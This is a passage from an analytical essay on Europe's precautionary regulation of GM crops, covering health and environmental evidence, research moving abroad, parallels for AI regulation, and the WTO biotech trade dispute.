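Even good records can hide a small effect. Doctors in the United States diagnose about two million new cancers a year. If GM food raised that number by 1%, it would cause about 20,000 extra cases a year, but nobody would notice them in a national trend that also reflects smoking, screening and an ageing population. A slow effect would be just as hard to see, because the American cancer figures stop in 2011, only fifteen years after the first big harvests, and some cancers take longer than that to appear. The committee raised this problem and added that something else in American life might have lowered cancer rates and hidden an increase due to GM food.

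The committee's overall conclusion also draws on animal studies and chemical analysis. Many of the feeding experiments used too few animals or had other flaws, but the committee judged that together they gave sufficient evidence of no harm. Livestock health records from before and after the introduction of GM feed showed no ill effects either. These records are useful because farm animals eat so much of it, although most are slaughtered too young to develop slow diseases. The committee found no evidence that the GM foods on sale posed a higher health risk than their ordinary equivalents. It cautioned that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects, good or bad, that careful study fails to detect.

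The comparison also can't show what would have happened with no safety testing, because the United States regulated these crops too. Before a Bt crop goes on sale there, the Environmental Protection Agency reviews safety tests, which the company usually has to carry out. The National Academies describe one test in which researchers fed mice Cry1F, the insecticidal protein in maize 1507, at a dose equivalent to a 90-kilogram person eating about a quarter of a cup of the pure protein. The mice showed no signs of poisoning. The disease figures therefore indicate only what Europe's stricter rules added to America's lighter ones, and no one has been able to measure any resulting benefit to human health.

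### Soya from the Americas

Europeans did not avoid GM crops altogether, because their farm animals ate them. Very little of the crops' modified genes or proteins seems to reach people through meat or milk. The National Academies found no evidence of Bt genes or proteins in the milk of cows and goats. In pigs, researchers found fragments of a Bt gene in the blood and organs but no intact copies, and gene fragments from ordinary food also pass into the body.

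The EU imports very large quantities of feed. In the year to June 2025, it bought 14.5 million tonnes of whole soybeans and 20.1 million tonnes of soybean meal, mostly from the United States and Brazil, according to eFeedLink (2025), a news service for the feed industry. From July 2025 to late April 2026, it imported another 10.5 million tonnes of beans, 41% from the United States and 40% from Brazil, according to Commission data reported by Datagro (2026). Williams' *EU soybean imports seen at 13.7M tons in 2026/27* forecasts Europe's own harvest at only about 3 million tonnes. Almost all the soya that American and Brazilian farmers now plant is GM.

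A hectare yields about 3.5 tonnes of soybeans, and crushing a tonne of beans yields about 0.8 tonnes of meal. By this rough calculation, Europe's imports for 2024–25 came from around 11 million hectares, more than 150 times the area of GM maize in the EU, although the same land also supplied soya oil to other buyers.

The European restrictions on cultivation had no effect on most of the GM crops that Europe used, because those crops were grown in the Americas, where any effects on the countryside also occurred. The restrictions didn't push soya farming abroad. Europe was importing soya long before anyone modified it, because the crop grows better in the Americas, and European farmers would probably have grown little more of it under looser rules.

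The clearest damage from genetically engineered crops is to weed control. Most herbicide-tolerant crops tolerate the same weedkiller, glyphosate. A few weeds may survive it because of a chance mutation, and if the farmer relies on glyphosate year after year, the descendants of those weeds take over. The National Academies found that weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate in many places. Herbicide use per hectare fell when farmers first adopted the crops, but the drop generally didn't last. The National Academies committee warned against reading much into the amount used, because a kilogram of one herbicide can be far more toxic than a kilogram of another.

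European farmers avoided this route to resistance, but they still have resistant weeds. English wheat growers, who don't grow GM crops, have struggled for decades with black-grass that survives several weedkillers. The committee recommended that farmers vary their methods of weed control, which would help whether or not their crops are GM.

Experts disagree about whether glyphosate harms people. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while EFSA considered a cancer risk unlikely. Canada's health agency objected that the cancer agency had not considered how much glyphosate people encounter, which meant it had assessed the hazard rather than the risk. Europe's crop rules did little to reduce either, since European farmers also spray glyphosate on ordinary fields.

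The National Academies found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but they stressed how hard it is to trace long-term changes. For example, glyphosate kills milkweed, which monarch caterpillars eat. Studies had not shown that this caused the butterfly's decline, but researchers disagreed about whether it played any part.

### StarLink and stray genes

The best-known failure to control a GM crop happened in the United States. StarLink maize contained Cry9C, a Bt protein that, like many food allergens, broke down slowly in digestion. For that reason, the Environmental Protection Agency allowed StarLink in 1998 for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. Farmers planted it on less than 1% of the country's maize land. In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found its DNA in taco shells, and companies then recalled some 300 products.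 Pollen had carried the gene into neighbouring fields, and farmers and grain merchants had mixed StarLink with other maize in shared trucks and silos.

The US Centers for Disease Control tested blood from 17 people who had reported reactions and found no antibodies to the engineered protein in StarLink corn. That made an allergy unlikely in those people, though it didn't settle whether StarLink could cause one. The contamination was very expensive and may not have harmed anyone. It showed that the Environmental Protection Agency could not keep a crop out of human food by approving it only for animals, and the agency stopped granting such approvals.

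The episode also supports one argument for precaution. Tests before sale can miss an allergen that people have never eaten, and the National Academies said checks after sale would be useful, though difficult. An earlier American review had called for such checks in 2004, but nobody had taken a step towards them by 2016.

Because Europe grows so few GM crops, it has also had less unwanted mixing of GM and other plants. The benefit is limited for maize, which has almost no wild relatives in Europe to cross with. Oilseed rape and beet do have wild relatives there, so keeping GM versions out prevented some spread that would have been hard to reverse. Much of the harm from stray genes is commercial, because organic and other non-GM crops sell for more and a farmer whose harvest contains GM material may lose that premium. The National Academies noted that the United States had not settled who should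 pay for such losses.

### Antibiotic-resistance genes

One European rule did target a specific hazard. When scientists insert a gene into plant cells, only a few cells take it up. To find those cells, they often add a second gene that protects against an antibiotic, then treat the batch with the drug so that only the modified cells survive. This marker gene stays in the finished crop, and the fear is that bacteria in soil or in the gut might pick it up and become harder to treat.

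Directive 2001/18 ordered governments to phase out marker genes that might harm health or the environment. The deadline in the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) was the end of 2004 for crops on sale and the end of 2008 for field trials. In April 2004 EFSA sorted the genes into three groups, as Times Higher Education's *EFSA provides scientific advice on the use of antibiotic resistance marker genes* (2004) describes:

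- Genes for resistance to kanamycin or hygromycin needed no restriction, because soil and gut bacteria often carry them already and doctors make little or no use of the drugs.
- Genes for resistance to ampicillin, streptomycin or chloramphenicol should stay in field trials.
- Genes for resistance to amikacin or tetracyclines should not appear in GM plants at all, since these drugs matter greatly in human medicine.

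EFSA thought bacteria would very rarely take up any of these genes. As a precaution, it still wanted the last group kept out "irrespective of considerations about the realistic importance of the health threat".

Spain acted on the advice within days, banning the planting of Bt176, a maize from the Swiss company Syngenta that carried an ampicillin-resistance gene. eFeedLink's *Spain Bans Syngenta's GM Corn* (2004) says Bt176 covered almost two-thirds of Spain's 32,000 hectares of GM crops. Syngenta called the ban "obviously political". The company stopped selling the seed in the EU after the 2005 season and did not seek to renew its approval, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2007), which withdrew the maize from the market. Spanish farmers could still plant MON810, another maize with the Bt trait.

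The gain in safety was probably tiny. In 2009 EFSA reported that nobody had shown a resistance gene passing from a GM plant to bacteria, in nature or in the laboratory. Resistance to kanamycin and streptomycin was already present in every environment researchers had examined, and antibiotic use is a major reason it spreads. Two members of EFSA's panel on biological hazards dissented. According to Greenpeace's *Disagreement in EFSA opinion puts future of BASF GM potato in doubt*, they argued that the probability of transfer ranged "from unlikely to high" and that the harm could not be assessed.

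Still, the measure placed little burden on breeders, who could keep the useful trait as long as they used another marker or removed the gene. It also covered crops that companies wanted to export to Europe, which gave them a reason to leave these genes out of seed for other countries too.

### Britain's farm trials

The best evidence that a GM crop could harm the environment in Europe comes from the Farm Scale Evaluations, a set of government-funded trials in Britain. Herbicide-tolerant crops let farmers kill weeds more thoroughly. Weeds feed insects, and both feed birds, so a field with fewer weeds may support less wildlife.

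*Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Heard, Hawes and colleagues, 2003) reported the results for weeds in about 60 fields each of beet, maize and spring-sown rape. The researchers split each field in two. The farmer sowed one half with an ordinary variety and managed it as usual, while the other half got a GM variety and a weedkiller that kills most plants. Both halves had the same weather and farmer and much the same soil, so most of the difference between them had to come from the crop and its spraying.

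Other teams counted animals. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reused the data, describes how researchers vacuumed insects off the weeds and soil in ten-second bursts, 2 and 32 metres from the field's edge.

In beet and rape, the GM halves had more weeds at first, then far fewer once the farmer had sprayed. Heard and colleagues found that both the final mass of the weeds there and the number of seeds they shed were between a sixth and a third of those in the ordinary halves. The soil afterwards held about 20% fewer weed seeds. In maize, by contrast, the GM halves had 82% more weed mass late in the season, and their weeds shed 87% more seeds. The variety of weed species hardly changed in any of the three crops.

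In January 2004 the British government's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment concluded that growing the GM beet and rape as they were grown in the trials would harm weeds and probably the animals that depend on them, such as farmland birds. It found no such problem with the maize. CORDIS's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* reports that English Nature, the official conservation agency, opposed commercial growing of the beet and rape but would accept the maize under certain conditions.

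The result for maize depended on which weedkiller farmers used on the non-GM crop. In many of the split fields, they had sprayed the non-GM half with atrazine, which kills a wide range of plants and which the EU was about to ban. FarmingUK's *Soil Association responds to ACRE report* says that ACRE wanted more research for this reason. The GM crop might have looked no better, or even looked worse, if it had been compared with maize grown with a gentler weedkiller.

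These trials are a good example of precaution as Stirling describes it. They tested a specific fear and compared the new crop with what farmers already did, and their results differed by crop. The voting in Brussels did none of this. But the 2003 results came from one country and didn't include bird counts, so the harm to birds was inferred from their food supply.

The harm came from efficient weed-killing, not from genetic modification as such. ACRE (2004) described the trials as a study of weed management. A farmer who hoed a beet field thoroughly would also leave little for birds to eat. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested letting weeds grow along field edges to make up for the loss. Breeders have since sold European farmers herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape and beet developed with older techniques that the GM rules exempt. Europe's rules therefore protected some farmland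 wildlife from one form of efficient weed-killing and left other forms legal.

### What farmers used instead of Bt maize

The alternative to insect-resistant crops may have been worse. Farmers who can't plant Bt maize still have to control caterpillars, and Klümper and Qaim found that insect-resistant crops cut pesticide quantities by 42% on average. The National Academies also found that farmers sprayed Bt maize and cotton less, and that their farms had more kinds of insects than similar farms that sprayed. In some Midwestern states, Bt maize has made the European corn borer, once an important pest, so rare that most farmers no longer need the Bt protein that kills it, and farmers who never bought Bt seed have benefited too.

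Europe would have gained less than these figures suggest. Many of its maize growers don't spray against corn borers. Some plough in the stubble where the caterpillars spend the winter, or release tiny wasps that attack the eggs. Without Bt maize, these farmers had extra work or a smaller harvest, but used little or no extra insecticide.

Mould is a less obvious risk. Caterpillars wound maize kernels, letting in fungi that can produce fumonisins, natural toxins that can harm people at high concentrations. The National Academies note that Bt maize could reduce this contamination. A ban on Bt maize may therefore have left slightly more fumonisin in some harvests without detectably improving food safety in other ways.

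Bt crops can also lose their benefits as pests become resistant. Resistant pink bollworm, a cotton pest, is now widespread in India. In the United States, regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary maize or cotton nearby as a refuge, so that insects without resistance would survive and breed with the few resistant ones. The committee thought this planting condition had worked, preserving a benefit that a ban would have lost.

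### The verdict for each hazard

The table gives a judgement on how Europe's rules changed each risk, compared with rules like those of the United States.

| Hazard | Risk in Europe | Risk elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Disease from GM food | Unchanged as far as anyone can detect; small or slow effects unknown | Unchanged |
| Antibiotic-resistance genes in crops | Reduced, but probably tiny to begin with | Perhaps slightly reduced |
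| Loss of wildlife in beet and rape fields | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Spread of GM genes to other plants | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Glyphosate-resistant weeds | Probably reduced a little | Unchanged |
| Insecticides and mould toxins in maize | Probably increased where governments barred Bt maize; amount unknown | Unchanged |
| Clearing of land for crops | Little changed | Possibly increased, if GM crops would have raised European yields |

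The claim that precaution leaves total risk unchanged is therefore well supported for food but wrong for farmland wildlife. Europe could have achieved most of the reductions in risk just by banning certain marker genes and limiting herbicide-tolerant beet and rape, and neither measure would have hindered Bt maize.

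## Research flight: work that stopped and work that moved

Europe's crop rules also affected research. From the late 1990s, companies and universities ran far fewer outdoor trials of GM plants in Europe, which critics of the rules often call research flight. The term implies that the work moved elsewhere. If it stopped instead, any danger from it ended, along with any good it would have done.

### Telling a move from a stop

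A fall in local activity doesn't show whether work moved or stopped. Suppose a town closes its swimming pool, which had 1,000 visitors a week, and the next town's pool gains 300. Suppose also that the summer was hot, and that similar pools too far away to be affected by the closure gained 200 visitors each. Then only about 100 of the 300 came because of the closure. The closed pool would also have been busier in the heat, with perhaps 1,200 visitors. The leakage rate, meaning the share of visits that moved next door, is therefore 100 divided by 1,200, or about 8%, rather than the 30% found by dividing 300 by 1,000.

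Corrected for such trends, the measure becomes

leakage rate = (actual activity elsewhere − expected activity elsewhere) / (expected activity here − actual activity here),

where "expected" means what would have happened without the rule. Nobody observes either expected figure. A researcher has to estimate them from places or fields that the rule didn't touch, and has to count activity in the same units on both sides. The alternative is to follow particular people and projects and see where they ended up. That avoids the noise in national totals, but the cases that attract attention may not be typical.

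### Field trials of GM crops

Before a company can apply to sell a GM crop in the EU, it has to grow the plant in small outdoor plots and collect safety data. It notifies the authority of the country where it wants to plant. The 1998 moratorium left these trials legal but removed much of the commercial reason for running them.

*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) found that field-trial notifications fell 76% between 1998 and 2001. The European figures below come from that paper, the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide*, and a Nature Biotechnology news story that the campaign site GM Watch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*. The American figures come from *Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* (Fernandez-Cornejo, Wechsler and colleagues, 2014), a US Department of Agriculture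 report.

| Year | EU trial notifications | US field releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 264 | 763 |
| 1998 | 254 | 1,071 |
| 2001 | 61 | 1,083 |
| 2002 | 56 | 1,194 |
| 2007 | 111 | 932 |

Between 1998 and 2001, annual notifications fell by 193 in the EU and rose by 12 in the United States. If the American total would otherwise have stayed level, the leakage rate was 6%. Ending the comparison in 2002 raises the rate to 62%. Comparing 1997 with 2001 gives 158%, although most of that American growth came before the European fall and so can't have resulted from it. Ending in 2003 would make the rate negative, because the American total dropped to 813 that year, well below its 1998 level.

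A number that depends this heavily on the choice of year is not worth much. The units also differ. An American notification covered one year, while Lheureux and Menrad put the average European one at 2.6 years, so each lost European notification represented more work. But a single American permit can cover many sites. The series does rule out a sudden, lasting jump in American trials to match Europe's collapse. It can't rule out a few dozen trials moving to the United States, where they would not show in a total of about a thousand. Nor can it rule out moves to countries such as China, where plant research was already growing for other reasons.

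One type of American trial did increase sharply as European trials declined. The US government issued 198 permits between 1991 and mid-2002 for plants engineered to make medicines and similar compounds, and most of the resulting trials took place from 1999 onward. Few of these trials could have moved from Europe, because the EU had received only 16 notifications for such plants between 1991 and 2001.

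### Why projects ended

In early 2002, the European Commission's research centre asked companies, universities and public institutes about their GM projects. According to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), a reprint of the Commission's press release, 39% of all respondents and 61% of private companies had cancelled projects in the previous four years.

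CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling. Others blamed the public's low acceptance of GM products or an uncertain market. These reasons are hard to separate, since a company that expects no approval also expects no sales. The respondents also had an interest in blaming the law, because they were answering a body that could help change it.

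The survey is decent evidence that work stopped. It is weak evidence of how many of the stoppages were unusual, because companies often cancel research projects and the survey had no American comparison group. It is even weaker evidence of where the work went. According to the press release, large companies had moved research and trials outside the EU, and Lheureux and Menrad expected them to continue, but neither source gave a count. Smaller companies, according to the release, had stopped taking part in innovative plant research. This difference is plausible because a multinational can move a project to a laboratory it already owns on another continent, while a firm with twenty employees usually can't.

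Large companies also came to run most of the trials that remained. The European Commission found that research institutes' share of EU trial notifications fell from about half in the early 2000s to 15% in 2007, while large companies' share rose from around 35% to almost 80%. It suggested several causes, including the cost of running trials, vandalism, and a shift in scientists' interests. Large companies can afford fences and destroyed trials more easily than university departments can. So a rule, and the hostility around it, may concentrate an activity in fewer organisations without moving it elsewhere.

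### Trials since the moratorium

Notifications recovered to 111 in 2007, though about 30 were in countries that had joined the EU since 2004. Then they fell again. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, found an 89% drop over the eight years to 2018, to about ten new notifications a year. This second decline began six years after the moratorium ended, so the moratorium alone can't explain it. Ichim also mentions hostile activists and the destruction of trials.

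Authorities in six countries approved 27 trials in 2025, according to *Focus on Contamination Risks* by VLOG, a German association for non-GM food. An approved trial might not take place. Many recent trials are of gene-edited plants, and Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) counts about 100 such trials across Europe, including Britain, since 2016.

Britain loosened its rules on gene-edited plants after leaving the EU. In an earlier count, VLOG's *More field trials with plants from New Genetic Engineering in Europe* listed 18 such trials in Britain since Brexit and 35 in the whole EU since 2016. Looser rules probably helped, though Britain already had strong plant science. We can't tell from this count how many of the 18 would otherwise have taken place in France or Germany.

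*Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of whether trials moved. Ricroch and colleagues examined collaborations in 33 scientific papers on trials of gene-edited crops and found no general trend of European laboratories shifting trials to permissive countries. Most of the laboratories had apparently held no trials or had not yet published them. The sample is small, and companies often don't publish their trials. Ricroch and colleagues also say that French researchers and companies had to take trials to Britain or Argentina, and that large German firms had moved research centres out of the EU. So some work clearly moved, but academic laboratories mostly seem to have gone without trials.

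Field trials of many gene-edited plants should become much easier once the EU's 2026 regulation starts to apply in mid-2028, according to *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026) from the DFG, Germany's main research funder. That will allow a better test of whether regulation was the main obstacle. If it was, these trials should become more common, while trials of plants still under the old GM law should not.

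### BASF goes to North Carolina

The best-documented move is by BASF, the German chemical company behind the Amflora potato. In January 2012, less than two years after the Commission finally approved Amflora, BASF said it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and close sites in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) went further, reporting that BASF was ending all its GM plant development in Europe and moving it to the United States.

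The company's own announcement, reposted in GM Watch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), describes a more limited move. BASF planned to transfer 123 jobs from the two German sites to other plant science sites, mainly Raleigh, and to eliminate 78, with Europe losing 140 jobs overall. If all 78 eliminated jobs were European, then 62 jobs, or 44% of Europe's loss, moved outside Europe, and the other 61 transfers stayed on the continent. BASF kept its research centres in Ghent and Berlin and said it would strengthen them because both cities had excellent universities and institutes.

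BASF stopped developing crops meant only for European fields, including three starch potatoes, a potato that resists late blight and a wheat that resists fungal disease. Nobody in North Carolina took over this work because the crops were not intended for American farmers. BASF continued its work on higher-yielding and drought-tolerant crops for the Americas, much of it with Monsanto. It also maintained its European applications for the potatoes at first, but in January 2013 it dropped the remaining ones, citing regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy its fields (BASF 2013).

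BASF said it was leaving because most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe didn't accept the technology. Peter Eckes, who ran the plant science business, also cited regulation, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). BASF could legally research GM plants in Germany, and continued to do so in Berlin, but it moved because it saw little prospect of selling them nearby.

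Some of the growth in North Carolina would have happened anyway. A month after the announcement, BASF (2012) said it would spend $33 million on laboratories, greenhouses and offices there. But the money was partly for insecticide research, and the plant science unit had been on the site since 1998. Crediting the whole investment to European regulation would therefore overstate the regulation's effect.

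The move also did not secure the jobs for long. BASF (2016) announced that it would eliminate about 350 of its 700 plant biotechnology research jobs, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. It was giving up projects that were technically very hard and would have needed a lot more time and money. So Europe still had at least 180 of these jobs four years after BASF had supposedly left, and moving to North America did not protect research from failing for ordinary reasons.

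### Stem cells and the money that came from elsewhere

A second case, from the United States, has a better comparison group. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them destroys an embryo a few days old, which Bush opposed on moral grounds. Federal money could pay only for work on cell lines that already existed. Research on new lines remained legal with other funding.

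*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how the policy affected American output. It compared later papers that cited the field's founding discoveries with papers in RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that the US government did not restrict. American stem-cell output fell 35 to 40% below the level expected from this comparison, a baseline that the crop data lack.

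Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then output recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators accounted for the recovery. Elite universities could more easily find private donors, and a partner in Britain or Israel could work with cells that a federally funded American laboratory could not use.

International collaboration complicates the idea of displacement, because a paper by an American and a British scientist counts as American output even if the restricted experiments took place in Britain. The national total recovers even though some of the lab work has moved abroad. The recovery was also uneven, since researchers at less famous universities had fewer ways around the rule. As with Europe's GM trials, the restriction changed both who did the work and how much they did.

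Funding limits are also less restrictive than bans. A laboratory that loses a grant can look for another, but a company that can't sell a crop in Europe has no other way to reach European farmers. The American recovery is therefore weak evidence of how quickly work would recover from a ban.

### Investment in European technology companies

For AI, much of the argument about flight concerns money. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, when the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. Afterward, relative to the American companies, EU companies got about 18% fewer deals, and their average deal was about 40% smaller.

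These effects are large, but they cover only the first months of the law, when investors were least sure what it meant. They are also hard to read as evidence of flight. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and a new law sends ten of them from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 and America 110, a gap of 20. If the ten deals had vanished instead, the gap would be ten. The gap alone doesn't show whether the deals moved or vanished. Jia, Jin and Wagman's result therefore suggests that the GDPR made European companies less attractive to investors, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that the money went to America.

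Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The EU's AI Act did not cause those moves, since it only entered into force in August 2024. Any estimate of departures due to the Act therefore has to subtract the companies that would have left anyway.

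A headquarters can also move without its staff, as BASF's partly did. American investors often prefer to invest in American companies, so a founder in Paris may register a parent company in Delaware and keep the engineers in Paris. In a table of company addresses, this looks the same as if the staff had moved too.

### Capital, energy, market size and pay

Capital is the most obvious alternative explanation. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, but its AI investment was 24 times as large. Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't account for that gap. Britain kept a version of the GDPR, though, so privacy law may have contributed.

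In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral, a Paris developer of general AI models that is directly subject to the Act. One deal doesn't settle how the Act affects investment, but it suggests that the law had not made such companies impossible to fund.

Energy prices matter mainly for data centres. Draghi found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. That is a good reason to train a large model in Texas, but a weaker reason to move the people who design it, since they can rent computers remotely.

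Market size attracts companies, as it did BASF. A start-up in Ohio can sell across a continent in one language, while one in Portugal soon has to deal with other languages, tax systems and company laws. Some of these barriers are regulatory, but they aren't precautionary, and repealing the AI Act wouldn't remove them. Pay attracts individuals, and a researcher whose salary would triple in California has a reason to move however the EU regulates AI.

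The AI Act also weakens one motive for leaving. It applies to systems sold or used in the EU wherever the developer is based, and it largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A company that moves from Berlin to San Francisco but keeps its German customers still has the same obligations to them. Moving helps only if the company gives up those customers or delays selling to them. The Act may therefore affect where companies sell first more than where they do their research, although founders often end up living near their first customers.

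To isolate the Act's effect, a researcher could compare companies whose products fall under its stricter requirements with similar European companies whose products don't. Capital, electricity and pay would be much the same for both groups. If the first group left more often after 2024, regulation would be the likely reason.

### What a move does to risk

Even work that has clearly moved may be more or less dangerous in its new home. Let *ℓ* be the leakage rate and *r* the risk of each unit of work in the new place, compared with the old. For harms that rise in step with activity, the share of the loss that the rule removes (*e* in the earlier threshold formula) is then

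*e* = 1 − *ℓr*.

The table shows the change in total risk from the work that the rule drove out.

| Share that moves | New host has half the risk | Equal risk | Three times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | down 88% | down 75% | down 25% |
| 50% | down 75% | down 50% | up 50% |
| 100% | down 50% | no change | triples |

If oversight is equally strict where the work moves, the rule fails to lower risk only if all the work moves. If oversight there is looser, the rule can raise total risk even when much of the work stops, provided *r* exceeds 1/*ℓ*. At the 44% suggested by BASF's jobs, the work that moved would have to become about 2.3 times as risky. That seems unlikely for research on GM crops in the United States, where the Department of Agriculture also has to authorise field trials.

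Research can also move to a country with stricter oversight. This is less often discussed, but the stem-cell case may include an example. Britain licensed embryo research through a national regulator, while the United States had no federal licensing system for privately funded work. An American who arranged for the restricted experiments to take place in a British laboratory therefore put them under closer supervision. This did nothing for people who opposed any destruction of embryos, since they objected to it equally in both countries.

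For AI, *r* depends on resources as well as rules. A researcher who leaves a European university for a leading American company may get a thousand times the computing power, and so be able to build a far more capable model. The company may also have better security and a safety team, and a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The move could therefore raise or lower the overall risk, and the European regulator will find it harder to tell which because the researcher is no longer within its reach. If the resulting model can harm people across borders, Europe also remains exposed to some of the risk.

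## Trade disputes over one market's precaution

Europe's crop rules also affected people who never moved their work, because farmers and companies abroad wanted to sell to Europe. In May 2003 the three countries that grew most of the world's GM crops challenged the rules as a barrier to trade.

### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. They objected to the halt in EU approvals of biotech products since October 1998, and to national bans on crops the EU had already approved. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists their claims in its case record, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

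Most of the claims relied on the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from hazards such as pests and contaminated food. Governments may choose how much protection they want, but they have to meet conditions. The table shows the main conditions and what a WTO panel decided in September 2006.

| Obligation | Halt in approvals | National bans |
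|---|---|---|
| Complete approval procedures without undue delay | Breached | Not at issue |
| Base safety measures on a risk assessment | Not breached | Breached |
| Keep no safety measure without sufficient scientific evidence | Not breached | Breached |
| Avoid arbitrary differences in protection, discrimination between countries and needless limits on trade | Not breached | No finding against Europe |

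The complainants also cited the general trade treaty, which forbids governments to treat imports worse than domestic products or to block them with quotas and bans. They cited the WTO's agreements on agriculture and on technical rules for products too. Argentina added that Europe had neglected the needs of developing countries. Canada argued that Europe had deprived it of trade benefits it was entitled to expect, a claim that can succeed even if a government broke no specific rule. None of these claims produced a finding against Europe.

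Europe denied there had been a moratorium. The panel found that one had lasted from June 1999, when five governments announced they would block approvals, until August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the panel attributed the halt to what the five governments or the Commission had done or failed to do. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products it examined.

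The panel treated the moratorium as a postponement of approval decisions, not as a safety measure. The EU therefore didn't need a risk assessment for it, but did have to finish its approval procedures in reasonable time. The national bans were safety measures, so they did need one. The SPS Agreement lets a government act provisionally when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, which is the closest the agreement comes to the precautionary principle. But the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops. The panel concluded there was enough evidence for a proper risk assessment, and that none of the governments had based its ban on one.

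The trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho criticises this reasoning in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by the American Society of International Law. Cho points out that the panel did treat Europe's approval law as a safety measure, and that the moratorium was how Europe had applied that law. On that view, the panel should have asked whether science supported the moratorium, a much harder question that it avoided by calling the moratorium a matter of procedure.

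### What the panel did not decide

The panel didn't rule on whether GM crops are safe. It also didn't rule on whether Europe may require approval before a crop goes on sale, because the complainants had not challenged the approval law itself.

The panel also said little about precaution. Europe had cited the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on GM organisms that endorses a precautionary approach, to defend the national bans. The panel said it didn't have to consider the protocol because none of the three complainants had joined it. It also didn't decide whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, calling the question "complex" and "unsettled".

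Europe lost because it didn't finish its own procedures and because some of its governments disregarded the EU's own scientists, so the case doesn't prove that trade law forbids precaution. In 2013, the EU's General Court criticised the Commission for a similar failure, the long delay in deciding on maize 1507. A government that had assessed the crops promptly and refused them on the evidence would have been in a much stronger position.

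### After the ruling

The panel told Europe to end the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The Commission replied that the ruling was obsolete. According to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*, the EU had decided on ten GM products since the case began and was reviewing more than 30 others. American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year since 1998, though they had an interest in a high estimate.

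Canada and Argentina extended Europe's deadline several times and then settled, Canada in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010. Both accepted regular talks with the EU about GM crops. The United States instead asked the WTO in January 2008 for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions from Europe. Europe objected, the dispute went to an arbitrator, and in February both sides asked the arbitrator to stop work. The United States can restart the process under terms agreed with Europe, and USTR still lists the case as pending.

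The EU had resumed import approvals by 2004, two years before the ruling. The case was already under way and may have encouraged the change, but Europe's dependence on imported feed also encouraged it.

The ruling did even less for cultivation, since the Amflora potato was the only crop approved for growing afterward. Since 2015 governments have been free to ban a crop without claiming that it is unsafe, so the panel's objection to their earlier bans has less force. Winning the case gave American farmers, at most, more access to Europe's feed market, and European farmers gained almost nothing.

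### How Europe's caution reached other countries

Exporters of grain and seeds have a practical reason to follow European approvals, because the EU may turn away a cargo at the port if it contains traces of an unapproved variety. Grain travels in bulk through shared silos, trains and ships, so a new seed that raises one farmer's harvest can endanger the whole country's sales if the EU has not approved it.

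For years Argentina, one of the three complainants, withheld new GM crops from its own farmers until Europe had approved them for import. Canadian growers had a GM flax withdrawn in 2001 because they feared losing European customers. Traces of it still turned up in shipments in 2009, and sales to Europe collapsed. Buyers' preferences mattered as well as the law. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat after North American farmers warned that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse it.

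In these cases the delay spread to other countries, which would have lowered risk there if the crops had been dangerous. As far as anyone can tell, the crops posed no extra danger as food, so exporters shared the losses from a false alarm about food safety.

The most disputed case is Zambia's refusal of genetically modified (GM) food aid in 2002. Drought had struck southern Africa, and nearly three million Zambians needed food aid. The United States offered maize that included GM varieties, but President Levy Mwanawasa's government turned it down. Officials cited concerns about health, the risk to local maize if farmers planted the grain, and exports to Europe. The World Food Programme then had to find other grain while people were short of food.

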